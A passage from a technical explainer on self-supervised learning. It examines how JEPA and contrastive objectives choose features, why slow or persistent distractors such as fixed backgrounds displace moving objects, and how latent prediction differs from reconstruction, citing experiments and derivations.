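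Speech offers a natural test because the speaker stays the same for many seconds, while the phonemes (the individual speech sounds) change quickly but follow patterns. Gorgan Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2024), in *Learning predictable factors from sequences*, trained networks on LibriSpeech recordings. The representation learned by a slowness objective was useful for identifying speakers but not phonemes. The representation learned with a dedicated predictor network was useful for both. The table doesn't cover this case, since phonemes aren't independent variables that each evolve alone, but the effect is in the direction we would expect from it.

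Whether a variable is predictable also depends on how flexible the predictor network is. For example, suppose a dial's readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a reading of $x$ is always followed by $1 - 2|x|$. The present and next readings have zero correlation, so a linear predictor does no better on the dial than on flicker. A predictor that can compute absolute values can predict the next reading without error.

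### Ten versions of the daylight

Now let the encoder compute nonlinear functions again. Suppose daylight $z$ is Gaussian and evolves as $z' = 0.99z + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$ so that the total variance stays at one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1\mid z] = 0.9801\,z^2 + 0.0199 - 1 = 0.9801\,(z^2 - 1).$$

So $z^2 - 1$ is also an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue 0.9801. It is uncorrelated with $z$, and dividing it by $\sqrt2$ gives it unit variance. Without a predictor, its loss is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for crowding. A two-coordinate latent will therefore hold daylight and its square, even though daylight alone determines both.

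The problem gets worse with more coordinates. For a Gaussian variable of this kind, the eigenfunctions are the Hermite polynomials, and the first two after the constant are $z$ and $z^2 - 1$. Klindt and colleagues use the classical result that the polynomial of degree $d$ has eigenvalue $r^d$. Since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ and $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$, daylight and nine nonlinear functions of it rank above crowding. An encoder with ten coordinates could use all of them for functions of daylight and still have an effective rank of 10. Adding a linear predictor doesn't help, because squaring these positive eigenvalues preserves their order.

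Products can waste coordinates in the same way. Let $s$ be $1$ when the warning lamp is on and $-1$ when it is off. The product $sz$ is uncorrelated with both $s$ and $z$, and its one-step correlation is −0.99, so with a predictor its loss is exactly as low as daylight's.

For two Gaussian variables, the faster one beats the square of the slower one only if $r_{\text{fast}} > r_{\text{slow}}^2$, meaning that it loses its correlation less than twice as fast as the slower one. When Klindt and colleagues gave their variables unequal rates in an experiment, the encoder recovered the square of the slow variable instead of the fast variable, as predicted. This condition also matters for theorems about recovering true variables, because they rest on the same eigenvalues.

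Researchers working on SFA tried to remove the duplicates explicitly. *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* (Blaschke, Zito and Wiskott, 2007) combines slowness with a requirement that the outputs be statistically independent. *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* (Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott, 2014) presents a method that extracts the slowest source first, removes its nonlinear transformations from the data, and then extracts the next source. In simulations, the method recovered two audio signals from a complicated nonlinear mixture. But errors build up with each extraction, and Klindt and colleagues describe the procedure as fragile beyond a handful of sources.

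Decorrelation permits duplicates because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. The square of daylight is high both when $z$ is very low and when it is very high, so the best-fitting line is flat. For the same reason, $X$ and $|X|$ counted as two dimensions of variation under whitening.

If the latent is jointly Gaussian, its uncorrelated coordinates are also independent, so one cannot be a nonconstant function of another. SIGReg can detect the squared form $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ even from that coordinate alone, because its values never fall below −0.71 and a Gaussian has no lower bound.

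In general, though, checking each coordinate separately would not be enough. Let $w$ equal $z$ when $|z|$ is above about 1.54 and $-z$ otherwise. Then $w$ is exactly Gaussian and uncorrelated with $z$, yet $z$ determines it. The sum $z + w$ reveals this dependence, because it is exactly zero about 88 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to test random directions, as SIGReg does, because they combine the coordinates.

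Even a jointly Gaussian latent may not give crowding a clean coordinate of its own. In an extreme case, one variable hardly changes between observations and another takes an unrelated value each time. An encoder could lay the slow variable along a path that winds back and forth across the plane, like the track of a lawnmower, and use the fast variable to set the position across the width of the track. The latent distribution can then be exactly Gaussian even though both coordinates mostly reflect the slow variable. The fast variable is still encoded, as it has to be, but it accounts for very little of the variance. How close real encoders come to this depends on how sharply they can bend the path and how much faster one variable changes than the other.

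### Variables that never change within a sequence

Functions with eigenvalue 1, which keep the same value throughout a sequence, rank highest. In *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2026) use these functions to explain why JEPAs trained on time series often group the series by type without labels. They assume that every series belongs to one of $m$ *regimes*, such as "slow sine wave" or "rising trend", and never leaves it. The indicator of a regime is 1 for series in that regime and 0 for all others.

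With a linear predictor $M$, they split the prediction error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\lVert Mf(x) - (Tf)(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (Tf)(x) - f(x')\rVert^2.$$

The first part of the prediction error is the gap between the prediction and the expected next latent. The second part is the gap between the expected next latent and the actual one, and only the encoder can reduce it. Regime indicators never change, so if the encoder computes them and $M$ is the identity matrix, both parts are zero.

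Ruiz-Morales and colleagues tested this on 18 kinds of synthetic series, or regimes, with 10,000 series of each kind. The encoder received a window of 768 time steps, and the target was a window of the same length 256 steps later. They then sorted the latents of unseen series into 18 clusters and measured *purity*, the share of series that belong to the most common regime in their cluster. Random clusters would have a purity of about 6 per cent. The JEPA, with a nonlinear predictor, averaged 65.5 per cent, and an autoencoder with the same encoder design averaged 38.8. The JEPA's latents therefore track the regimes much better than the autoencoder's, but they are well short of perfect even though the data were built to satisfy the theory's assumption.

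A separate experiment used a linear predictor initialised at the identity. After training, the predictor differed from the identity by only 2.3 per cent and moved the cluster centres by 0.8 per cent on average. This shows that the solution in the theorem is stable. It is weaker evidence that training would find that solution from other starting points, since a randomly initialised predictor reached the same low loss with a dense matrix nothing like the identity.

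Encoders other than the indicators can also reach zero loss. A constant encoder does, so separating the regimes depends on whatever prevents collapse. The paper's data contain another example. One sine wave completes 10 cycles in 1,024 steps, so a shift of 256 steps is two and a half cycles and inverts the wave. A coordinate that follows this wave and is zero for every other regime flips its sign from the context to the target, like the warning lamp. A free linear predictor can forecast this coordinate without error, but an identity predictor gets its sign wrong. The proof that only functions constant within each regime reach zero loss also assumes that the predictor acts as the identity.

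Ruiz-Morales and colleagues also conclude that a near-identity predictor helps the model find an interpretable solution among mathematically equivalent mixtures. Their argument doesn't establish this for the indicators themselves. If the indicators never change, no mixture of them changes either, so the identity predicts every mixture perfectly, and a dense predictor must have some other explanation. The latent had 32 coordinates for 18 regimes, so the matrix may differ from the identity only in directions that the latents don't use, or the encoder may also have kept quantities that change predictably. A near-identity predictor brings back the slowness bias by penalizing predictable change, but it doesn't give each regime its own coordinate.

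The theorem also does not distinguish regimes that matter from ones that don't. On the street corner, the indicator of a particular poster has eigenvalue 1 for the same reason as the indicator of a rising trend. In the experiments with distracting backgrounds, this kind of pattern competes with useful variables.

### The time step

Each of these correlations depends on the time between the two observations as well as on the variable. For drifting variables like daylight and crowding, a one-step correlation of $r$ becomes $r^n$ over $n$ steps. If we pair frames ten steps apart, daylight's correlation is 0.90 and crowding's is 0.35. At a hundred steps, daylight's is 0.37 and crowding's is almost zero, so the loss treats crowding like flicker.

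The warning lamp switches state every frame, so its correlation between consecutive frames is −1. If we instead pair every frame with the one two steps later, the lamp is always in the same state in both, and its correlation is 1. By this measure, the fastest variable in the scene is as constant as the poster. Creutzig and Sprekeler note that such fast but highly predictable components arise only in discrete time. In continuous time, they expect slowness and predictability to rank components in the same order.

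A longer step doesn't remove the duplicates of a drifting variable. Making the step $n$ times as long raises the correlations of daylight's square and of crowding to the power $n$, so whichever was larger stays larger. With a very short step, all correlations are close to 1 and every variable's loss is close to zero, so the loss barely distinguishes the variables.

Klindt and colleagues saw something similar using a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. They trained encoders with LeJEPA's loss on pairs of images taken 1 to 64 frames apart in recorded movements, then fitted linear probes for the two joint angles.

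| Frames apart | Correlation: shoulder, wrist | Variance explained by the probe (%): shoulder, wrist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | 71, none |
| 4 | 0.997, 0.991 | 51, 43 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 80, 78 |
| 16 | 0.981, 0.963 | 63, 87 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 55, 77 |

The encoder missed the wrist entirely at a separation of one frame and did best overall at 8 frames. By these correlations, the wrist loses its correlation about three times as fast as the shoulder at 4 frames, but slightly less than twice as fast at 16, where the wrist was easiest to read. This roughly agrees with the rule for duplicates, although that rule assumes Gaussian variables and these joint angles are far from Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues say the results peak at intermediate separations because the arm has moved enough to provide a signal and the changes in its angles are also close to Gaussian.

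A time step that suits one variable may therefore hide another. Gorgan Mohammadi and colleagues also varied how far ahead their speech networks had to predict, and they discuss predicting over several time scales at once as a possible remedy.

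## Can a persistent but unimportant pattern crowd out everything else?

The poster on the street corner stays the same throughout a clip, so a JEPA can predict it without error. The ball is also predictable, so the encoder could keep it as well. Several groups have tested whether the encoder still retains the things that move when a fixed, useless pattern is added to a scene.

### A dot in front of fixed noise

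*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) first demonstrated this for JEPAs. Its videos show a blurred dot wandering around a square for 17 frames. The predictor receives the dot's displacement at each step (the *action*), so it could in principle work out every later position from the first frame. The background behind the dot is either random pixel values or small photographs. With *changing* noise, every frame has a new background. *Fixed* noise keeps the same background throughout a sequence and varies it only between sequences, like the poster.

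The experimenters trained JEPAs on 1 million sequences, using either VICReg's penalties or SimCLR's negatives to prevent collapse, then fitted a linear probe to predict the dot's position from the learned representations. The probe worked well when the noise changed, but failed when the noise was fixed, even though the experimenters had tried 100 settings for each type and brightness of noise. With a model trained to reconstruct the frames, the dot's position could be recovered under both kinds of noise, as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

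To explain the failure, Sobal and colleagues describe an encoder that copies the noise. Suppose each latent coordinate holds the noise value at one background pixel, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. Then every term of the VICReg loss is zero:

- The prediction error is zero because the noise is the same in both frames.
- The variance penalty is zero if the noise varies enough between sequences.
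- The covariance penalty is zero, apart from chance correlations in a batch, because the noise values at different pixels are independent.

The loss can't go any lower, and the latent contains nothing about the dot. With normally distributed noise, the same encoder also minimises SimCLR's loss in the limit of infinitely many negatives.

This shows only that the loss doesn't require the dot, not that it favours dropping it. The latent had 512 coordinates. If 510 of them copied noise and two held the dot's position, the VICReg loss could still be close to zero, because the actions make the dot predictable. The loss is therefore nearly the same for an encoder that keeps the dot and one that drops it. The experiments show that training finds the one that drops it, probably because the predictor can handle fixed noise by copying it but has to learn what the actions do to follow the dot.

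A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The actions moved one dot, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still. The errors below are in units of the square's side.

| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
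| Supervised on positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Both JEPAs located the stationary dot much better than the two moving dots. Sobal and colleagues conclude that the JEPAs failed to capture the moving dots, but this may be too strong for SimCLR. The probe read positions from latents that the predictor had rolled forward from the first frame. Even the supervised network had an error of 0.180 on the random dot, because it couldn't predict the moves. SimCLR's error of 0.193 on the controlled dot is about what we would expect if the latent recorded where the dot started but didn't track its later moves.

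### A few shared bits are enough

Researchers had already seen something similar in still images, where the competing pattern persists across two distorted copies of a picture instead of across time. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added channels encoding a random integer to each picture. The distortions didn't change these channels, so both copies carried the same integer. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size didn't prevent this, and a preliminary test of BYOL, which uses no negative examples, showed the same problem.

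This seems to happen because the loss saturates once the integer identifies the right partner, as it can with the poster. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates needed to keep the task hard, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion.

The competing pattern can also be a natural part of the image. Chen and colleagues also placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, keeping one at 20 pixels across and enlarging the other. When both were 20 pixels across, a linear classifier on SimCLR's representation recognised the fixed-size digit 98.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 87.5 per cent when the other digit was 50 pixels across, and to 24.9 per cent at 60 pixels, not far above the 16.6 per cent for an untrained network. A supervised network stayed at about 99 per cent throughout. Since both digits were equally part of the image, their relative size determined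 which one the encoder kept.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can minimise the InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or discards any one feature. The proof assumes independent features, each spread uniformly over a sphere, and infinitely many negatives. The team also trained 33 encoders on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse.

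Making the task harder, for example by choosing negatives that resemble the observation, reversed the pattern, so the encoder represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Another theorem in the paper explains this trade-off. If an observation, its partner and all its negatives share a feature, every optimal encoder discards that feature, because it can't help distinguish the partner from the negatives.

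Robinson and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by weakening the features that the encoder already uses. They lowered the partner's similarity score by a fixed amount, raised each negative's score by the same amount, and trained on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Colour, shape and texture could all be read out more accurately at each of three settings of the loss. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4 to 81.1 per cent.

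### Choosing negatives from the same clip

For video, the theorem about shared features suggests a remedy of taking the negatives from other moments of the same clip. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) tested this on the moving dot and on real video of a swinging pendulum with digitally added noise.

They first reproduced the failure with the usual negatives, taken from other clips. As they made the noise more persistent, the error on the dot's position rose steadily until it was close to the error from guessing. Longer clips didn't help, since fixed noise identifies a clip of any length.

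The failure is visible in the latent space of the pendulum experiment. With two latent coordinates and no added noise, the latents formed a ring ordered by the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into clusters belonging to different clips. Within a clip, the latents still traced an arc as the pendulum swung, but the arcs from different clips didn't line up. The encoder had kept some information about the angle but hadn't encoded it the same way in every clip, so a researcher looking for one coordinate that tracks the angle would not find it.

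With negatives from the same clip, the ring reappeared, and the errors under fixed noise fell to about those of a supervised network. The method performed worst when the noise lasted about as long as the clip, because such noise varies within the clip but is still predictable. Each clip also has to cover a wide range of the system's states. But if a pendulum swings through more than one full period in a clip, some negatives show the same physical state as the partner, and the loss still pushes their latents apart.

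The remedy also removes the incentive to encode anything else that is constant within a clip. If the pendulum's length differed from clip to clip, it would matter a great deal for explaining the motion, but the loss would provide no more incentive to encode it than to encode the poster.

### Losing the ball in Pong

None of these experiments used SIGReg, but Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure with it in *MotionJEPA*. They trained LeWorldModel, the video JEPA of Maes and colleagues, on three simple games. Pong has a ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over cacti beneath drifting clouds. In Golf, a player steers a ball between moving bars and a rotating cross, on a wooden background. Each game has at most eight variables besides velocities, and the latent had 192 coordinates, which left plenty of room for all of them.

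After training, they fitted flexible nonlinear probes. An error of 1 is what a probe gets by always guessing the average.

| Variable | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel, default | LeWorldModel, tuned | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.006 |
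| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Dino: clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| Golf: ball | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.033 |
| Golf: bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.095 |
| Golf: background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.033 |

With default settings, LeWorldModel kept the score in Pong but lost the ball and the bats. An encoder with random weights had retained them fairly well, so training removed information that was there at the start. Karmann and colleagues observed this removal during training on Dino. The error on the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 in the first 5,000 training steps, then climbed back to 1 by step 20,000, a rise that was not visible in the training loss.

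The score is only two numbers, but it can displace other information from 192 coordinates because an encoder can also fill coordinates with nonlinear functions of a slow variable. These functions, like the square of the daylight, are slow too.

Tuning the weight on SIGReg made the bats recoverable and reduced the error on the ball. A tuned variant that applies SIGReg to all frames of all clips together did even better, with errors of 0.012 for the ball, 0.004 for the bats and 0.008 for the score. So on Pong, a well-tuned baseline does almost as well as the new method. But Karmann and colleagues chose the tuned settings by checking the probes against the games' true states, which a scientist looking for unknown variables can't do. Tuning also did little for Golf, where even the all-frames variant had an error of 0.312 on the ball.

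MotionJEPA adds a second target, the difference between successive frames. A separate encoder turns the difference image $x' - x$ into a vector $d$, and a small network $q$ has to predict $d$ from the latents of the two frames. Leaving out the actions and earlier frames that the predictor $g$ also receives, the loss is

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(x')\rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert q(f(x), f(x')) - d\rVert^2 + 0.25\,\text{SIGReg}(f(x)) + 2\,\text{SIGReg}(d).$$

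Subtracting the frames cancels everything that stays the same. The last term stops $d$ from collapsing, so $d$ has to describe changes, and $q$ can predict it only if the latents contain what changed. After training, the experimenters discard $q$ and the extra encoder. They use the same weights for all three games.

The losses also matter for control. Karmann and colleagues put a wood texture behind four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, and kept it fixed during each attempt. When planning 25 steps ahead, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 81.8 per cent for MotionJEPA. On the block-pushing task, LeWorldModel succeeded in only 4.0 per cent. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.2 per cent for LeWorldModel on the same task with a plain background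 and a somewhat different planning procedure.

### A moving object can win too

Zhu and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to backgrounds, which they call "physical representation laziness". In their test, a white ball bounces around by itself, and a planner has to steer a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. LeWorldModel's latents differed from frame to frame, as SIGReg requires, but they mostly reflected the white ball. The distance between two latents had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how far the white ball had moved and −0.01 with how far the red ball had moved.

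A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the red ball's position is missing, because the correlation was also near zero on two standard tasks where LeWorldModel succeeded in 85 and 66 per cent of attempts. The planning results are stronger evidence of a problem, since the model reached the target in only 1.1 per cent of attempts, even when the target was four steps away. Slowness doesn't obviously explain why the representation favoured the white ball, since both balls move and the predictor receives the actions that move the red one.

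Their remedy is a small extra network that has to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the latent during training. If $b_i$ lists the centre, width and height of the box around object $i$, the target is

$$y = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big],$$

where $W$ is a fixed set of frequencies. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the objects, so the network needn't tell identical balls apart. Success rose from 1.1 to 92.4 per cent with one white ball and from 1.9 to 67.2 with six. On four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already worked, the gains were between 2 and 5 points.

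### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy to try is a longer time step, which makes drifting variables such as daylight harder to predict but not the poster, which is the same after any number of frames. LeWorldModel failed on the wood texture even though it predicted five frames ahead. A longer step also makes fast variables look like noise.

Sobal and colleagues suggest giving the encoder frame differences or *optical flow* (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves) instead of the frames. This removes most of the poster, but it also removes a cyclist waiting at a red light, and the light itself until it changes. They acknowledge that such inputs lose background that may be useful and can still contain fixed noise.

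MotionJEPA avoids much of this loss by using the difference only as a target, while the encoder still receives whole frames. Removing its SIGReg term on the latents cut average planning success from 81.8 to 65.4 per cent. Flicker may be the method's weak point because it appears in every difference image. The encoder of differences could learn to ignore it, but the three games contain no such noise, so they don't test this.

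Another option is to make the latents vary over time. Karmann and colleagues applied SIGReg along the time axis of each clip and got nearly the opposite failure. In Pong, the tuned version kept the ball (with an error of 0.022) but lost the score and the bats, and in Golf it lost everything.

Actions help only if the network has to predict them. Sobal and colleagues' JEPAs and LeWorldModel all received the actions as input and still lost moving objects. Training a network to recover the action from two successive latents forces the encoder to keep whatever the action controls, but little else. In Sobal and colleagues' three-dot test, the encoder kept the controlled dot and lost the stationary one. In Pong it kept the bats, with an error of 0.002, and lost the ball and the score. Action prediction reached 77.2 per cent on the tasks with wood textures, and adding it to MotionJEPA raised that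 method's average to 86.4. However, it requires a record of the actions, which footage from a street camera doesn't have.

Zhu and colleagues' method needs even more prior knowledge. Someone has to decide which objects matter and supply their positions, which in these experiments came from the simulator. This requirement is reasonable for building a robot's planner, but it means the method can't reveal a variable that nobody has thought of.

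## How does the choice differ from that of a model trained to reconstruct its input?

A pixel loss gives most weight to whatever changes the pixels most, so the model that reconstructed the moving-dot videos kept the dot only when the noise wasn't much brighter than the dot. A latent-prediction loss has no such fixed scale, because the encoder can amplify a faint variable or shrink a strong one before the loss is computed. This loss instead favors variables that better predict their own values in the target.

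### Covariance and regression coefficient

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out this difference for linear networks. They assume independent features, each of which helps to predict only itself. Let $x$ be the value of one feature in the input and $x'$ its value in the target, both with mean zero. Two numbers then describe the feature:

$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}[x x'], \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}.$$

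The first is the feature's covariance with the target. (It is unrelated to the regularizer weight that usually has the same symbol.) The second, $\rho$, is the feature's *regression coefficient*, the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $x'$ from $x$. If the feature has the same variance in the input and the target, $\rho$ is also its correlation.

Suppose the glare on a wet road has variance 2 and covariance 1, and the ball's position has variance 1 and covariance 0.9. The glare has the larger covariance, but its $\rho$ is 0.5, while that of the ball's position is 0.9.

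The encoder is a product of $L$ weight matrices, and the predictor (or decoder) is one more matrix. The JEPA relies on a stop-gradient alone to avoid collapse. If $w$ is the strength with which the encoder passes on a feature, training changes it as follows:

$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \dot w = \lambda\, w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3, \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction:}\quad \dot w = \lambda\, w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3.$$

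The two equations differ only in the exponent of $w$ in the growth term, which is one higher for the JEPA. This is because a reconstruction model predicts $x'$ itself, whereas a JEPA predicts the encoded value $w x'$, which is tiny while $w$ is tiny.

Setting $\dot w = 0$ gives final strengths of $\rho^L$ for the JEPA and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction. Under the paper's assumptions, the predictor and every layer of the encoder have the same strength for a given feature. A JEPA's predictor is trained to turn $wx$ into the best guess of $wx'$, so its strength settles at $\rho$. Each encoder layer then also has strength $\rho$, and the $L$ layers multiply to $\rho^L$. In the reconstruction model, the encoder and decoder together must multiply $x$ by $\rho$. They consist of $L+1$ equal factors, so each factor is $\rho^{1/(L+1)}$, and the encoder's $L$ factors multiply to $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$.

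With four layers, the ball ends at 0.66 and the glare at 0.06 in the JEPA, compared with 0.92 and 0.57 in the reconstruction model. The JEPA therefore passes on the ball about ten times as strongly as the glare, while the reconstruction model passes it on 1.6 times as strongly. Adding layers to the JEPA widens the gap between the ball and the glare.

In this theory, the latent still retains the glare at a strength of 0.06, and a linear probe can recover it by multiplying the coordinate by 16. A researcher who looked only at the latent's main directions of variation would probably miss it.

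### Which features come first

The objectives can also differ in the order in which they learn features, which matters if training stops early. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small starting value of $w$. For encoders with more than one layer, Littwin and colleagues derive the approximate time that a feature needs to reach most of its final strength:

$$t_{\text{reconstruction}} \approx \frac{L}{\lambda(L-1)\,\varepsilon^{(L-1)/L}}, \qquad t_{\text{JEPA}} \approx \frac{L}{\lambda}\sum_{n=1}^{2L-1}\frac{1}{n\,\rho^{\,2L-1-n}\,\varepsilon^{n/L}}.$$

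A reconstruction model learns features in order of covariance. For the JEPA, the largest term in the sum ($n = 2L-1$) also depends only on covariance, but the remaining terms shrink as $\rho$ grows.

If four layers each start at strength 0.1, then by these formulas the reconstruction model learns the glare about 10 per cent sooner than the ball, while the JEPA learns the ball about 2 per cent sooner than the glare. If the layers start at 0.01 instead, the JEPA also learns the glare first. The regression coefficient can therefore reverse the order only if the starting weights aren't too small.

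The effect was much stronger in simulation. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer encoders with ordinary random starting weights on two sets of artificial features. In the first set, features with higher covariance also had higher regression coefficients, and both models learned them in the same order. In the second set, features with higher covariance had lower regression coefficients. The reconstruction model's order stayed the same, but the JEPA's reversed completely. With limited training, the two models could learn almost entirely different features.

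In their model of video, a low $\rho$ might come from noise. Fixed patterns brighten and fade over successive frames, and each frame adds fresh noise to the pixels, which lowers a pattern's regression coefficient $\rho$ but not its covariance $\lambda$. A pattern of strength 1 with a one-step correlation of 0.99 and a noise variance of 1 has $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\rho \approx 0.50$. A pattern of the same strength with a correlation of 0.95 and a noise variance of 0.25 has $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.76$. The JEPA favours the second pattern because it is less noisy, even though it changes faster. The poster on the street corner is constant and has little noise, so its $\rho$ is close to 1, and this theory gives no reason to expect a JEPA to drop it.

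The conference version of the paper adds a test on real photographs. Littwin and colleagues trained the JEPA of Assran and colleagues and a masked autoencoder on small ImageNet pictures, with the same style of masking. They then filtered the pictures to keep either the directions of high pixel variance, which held 75 per cent of the total variance, or those of low variance, which held the rest. Throughout training, the similarity between a model's latents for the unfiltered pictures and for the low-variance versions was higher in the JEPA, while the similarity for the high-variance versions was higher in the masked autoencoder. This result fits the theory, but the test measures the similarity of latents and doesn't identify any variable.

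The assumptions are strict. The network is linear and starts from small weights with every layer equally strong, although the simulations suggest that ordinary random weights give the same order. Both covariance matrices are diagonal with positive entries, which rules out the warning lamp that flips at every step and the light that predicts the cyclist. The JEPA also has no penalty on variance. VICReg and SIGReg push every coordinate towards the same variance, so we can't assume that the end point $\rho^L$ holds for them. The growth of $w$ doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues' result that a stop-gradient preserves the encoder's size, because they assumed a predictor that is always optimal, while here the predictor learns at the same pace as the encoder.

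### What a reconstruction model spends its capacity on

An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder performs *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that these are the wrong directions for recognising objects. They trained a classifier on TinyImageNet photographs filtered to keep only some directions. It reached 45 per cent accuracy with the leading directions, which account for 90 per cent of the pixel variance, and 55 per cent with the trailing directions, which account for 20 per cent.

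Deep autoencoders also learned the leading directions first. In natural images, the variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, and Balestriero and LeCun found that the trailing directions take exponentially longer to learn. They use this to explain why a masked autoencoder's features keep improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

Reconstruction error does not reliably show whether a model has learned the useful directions. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent.

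Reconstruction doesn't have to discard what matters. The latent can hold both the leading and the trailing directions if it is large enough and training lasts long enough. For images without a background, the leading directions worked well for classification, even with a latent only a fifth the size of the input.

In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) tested what models keep when the latent is too small to hold both signal and distractor, using a linear system whose true state they knew. A four-dimensional signal and a four-dimensional distractor both feed into 20 measurements, but the latent has only four coordinates. As they made the distractor stronger, a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that also regularizes its latents) lost the signal entirely and did worse than a random projection, while the JEPA kept most of the signal.

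Reconstruction also found the signal when given a larger latent, and prediction was useful for picking it out. When Potapov and colleagues ran PCA with eight components, the strong distractor pushed the signal into components five to eight, but a linear probe recovered it better from those than from the JEPA's latent. They then built an autoencoder that reconstructs from a larger latent and learns which four coordinates to pass to a predictor. It matched or beat the JEPA, except that without any distractor it had trouble choosing the right coordinates.

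### Masking changes the reward

Hiding part of the input makes reconstruction more selective. Balestriero and LeCun note that masking raises the ImageNet accuracy of autoencoders from about 50 to 74 per cent. They also prove, for the linear case, that adding Gaussian noise of equal variance to every pixel has no such benefit.

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give a simple reason. Consider a linear autoencoder with a single latent coordinate that reads the input along a direction $u$ of unit length. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels and $m$ the fraction of them that the mask hides. The part of the loss that rewards the choice of $u$ is proportional to

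$$u^\top \Sigma\, u \quad\text{without a mask,}\qquad m(1-m)\,u^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,u \quad\text{with one.}$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each pixel's own variance, which drops out under masking because a hidden pixel can't help predict itself. Speckle that is independent from pixel to pixel appears only on the diagonal, so encoding it no longer reduces the prediction error. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that when some pixels are much noisier than others, masked reconstruction can recover a shared feature from a number of samples proportional to the number of pixels. Under their conditions, ordinary PCA fails at any fixed ratio of samples to pixels, however large.

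The poster isn't penalized in this way. Its pixels vary together from clip to clip, so the visible part predicts the hidden part, and the model is still rewarded for encoding the poster. Masking protects against independent noise, but not against large irrelevant patterns. Standard SAEs lack even this protection, since they receive the whole activation they reconstruct.

### How large must the irrelevant variation be?

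Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, derived a condition under which each approach does better. Their data consist of important and irrelevant components. The reconstruction model is trained to recover the original input from a distorted copy. The latent model, which has no predictor, is trained to give two distorted copies of the same input the same latent, under a constraint much like whitening. Both models are linear and have just enough coordinates for the important components.

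Suppose a component has variance $v$ and the distortions add variance $t$ to it. Each model keeps the components that score highest on

$$\text{latent matching:}\quad \frac{v}{v+t}, \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction:}\quad \frac{v^2}{v+t}.$$

Littwin and colleagues write the latent model's score for a component as $\rho$, the share of the component's variation that survives the distortions. The reconstruction model's score is $\lambda\rho$, which is that share multiplied by the component's size, $\lambda$.

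Suppose one important variable has variance 1 and the distortions add 0.5 to that variance. The variable then scores 0.67 on both scales. An irrelevant variable has variance $g$, to which the distortions add $\alpha^2 g$. The experimenter wants $\alpha^2$ to be large enough that the irrelevant variable scores lower than the important one.

| Variance $g$ of the irrelevant variable | $\alpha^2$ must exceed, for reconstruction | $\alpha^2$ must exceed, for latent matching |
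|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no distortion needed | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
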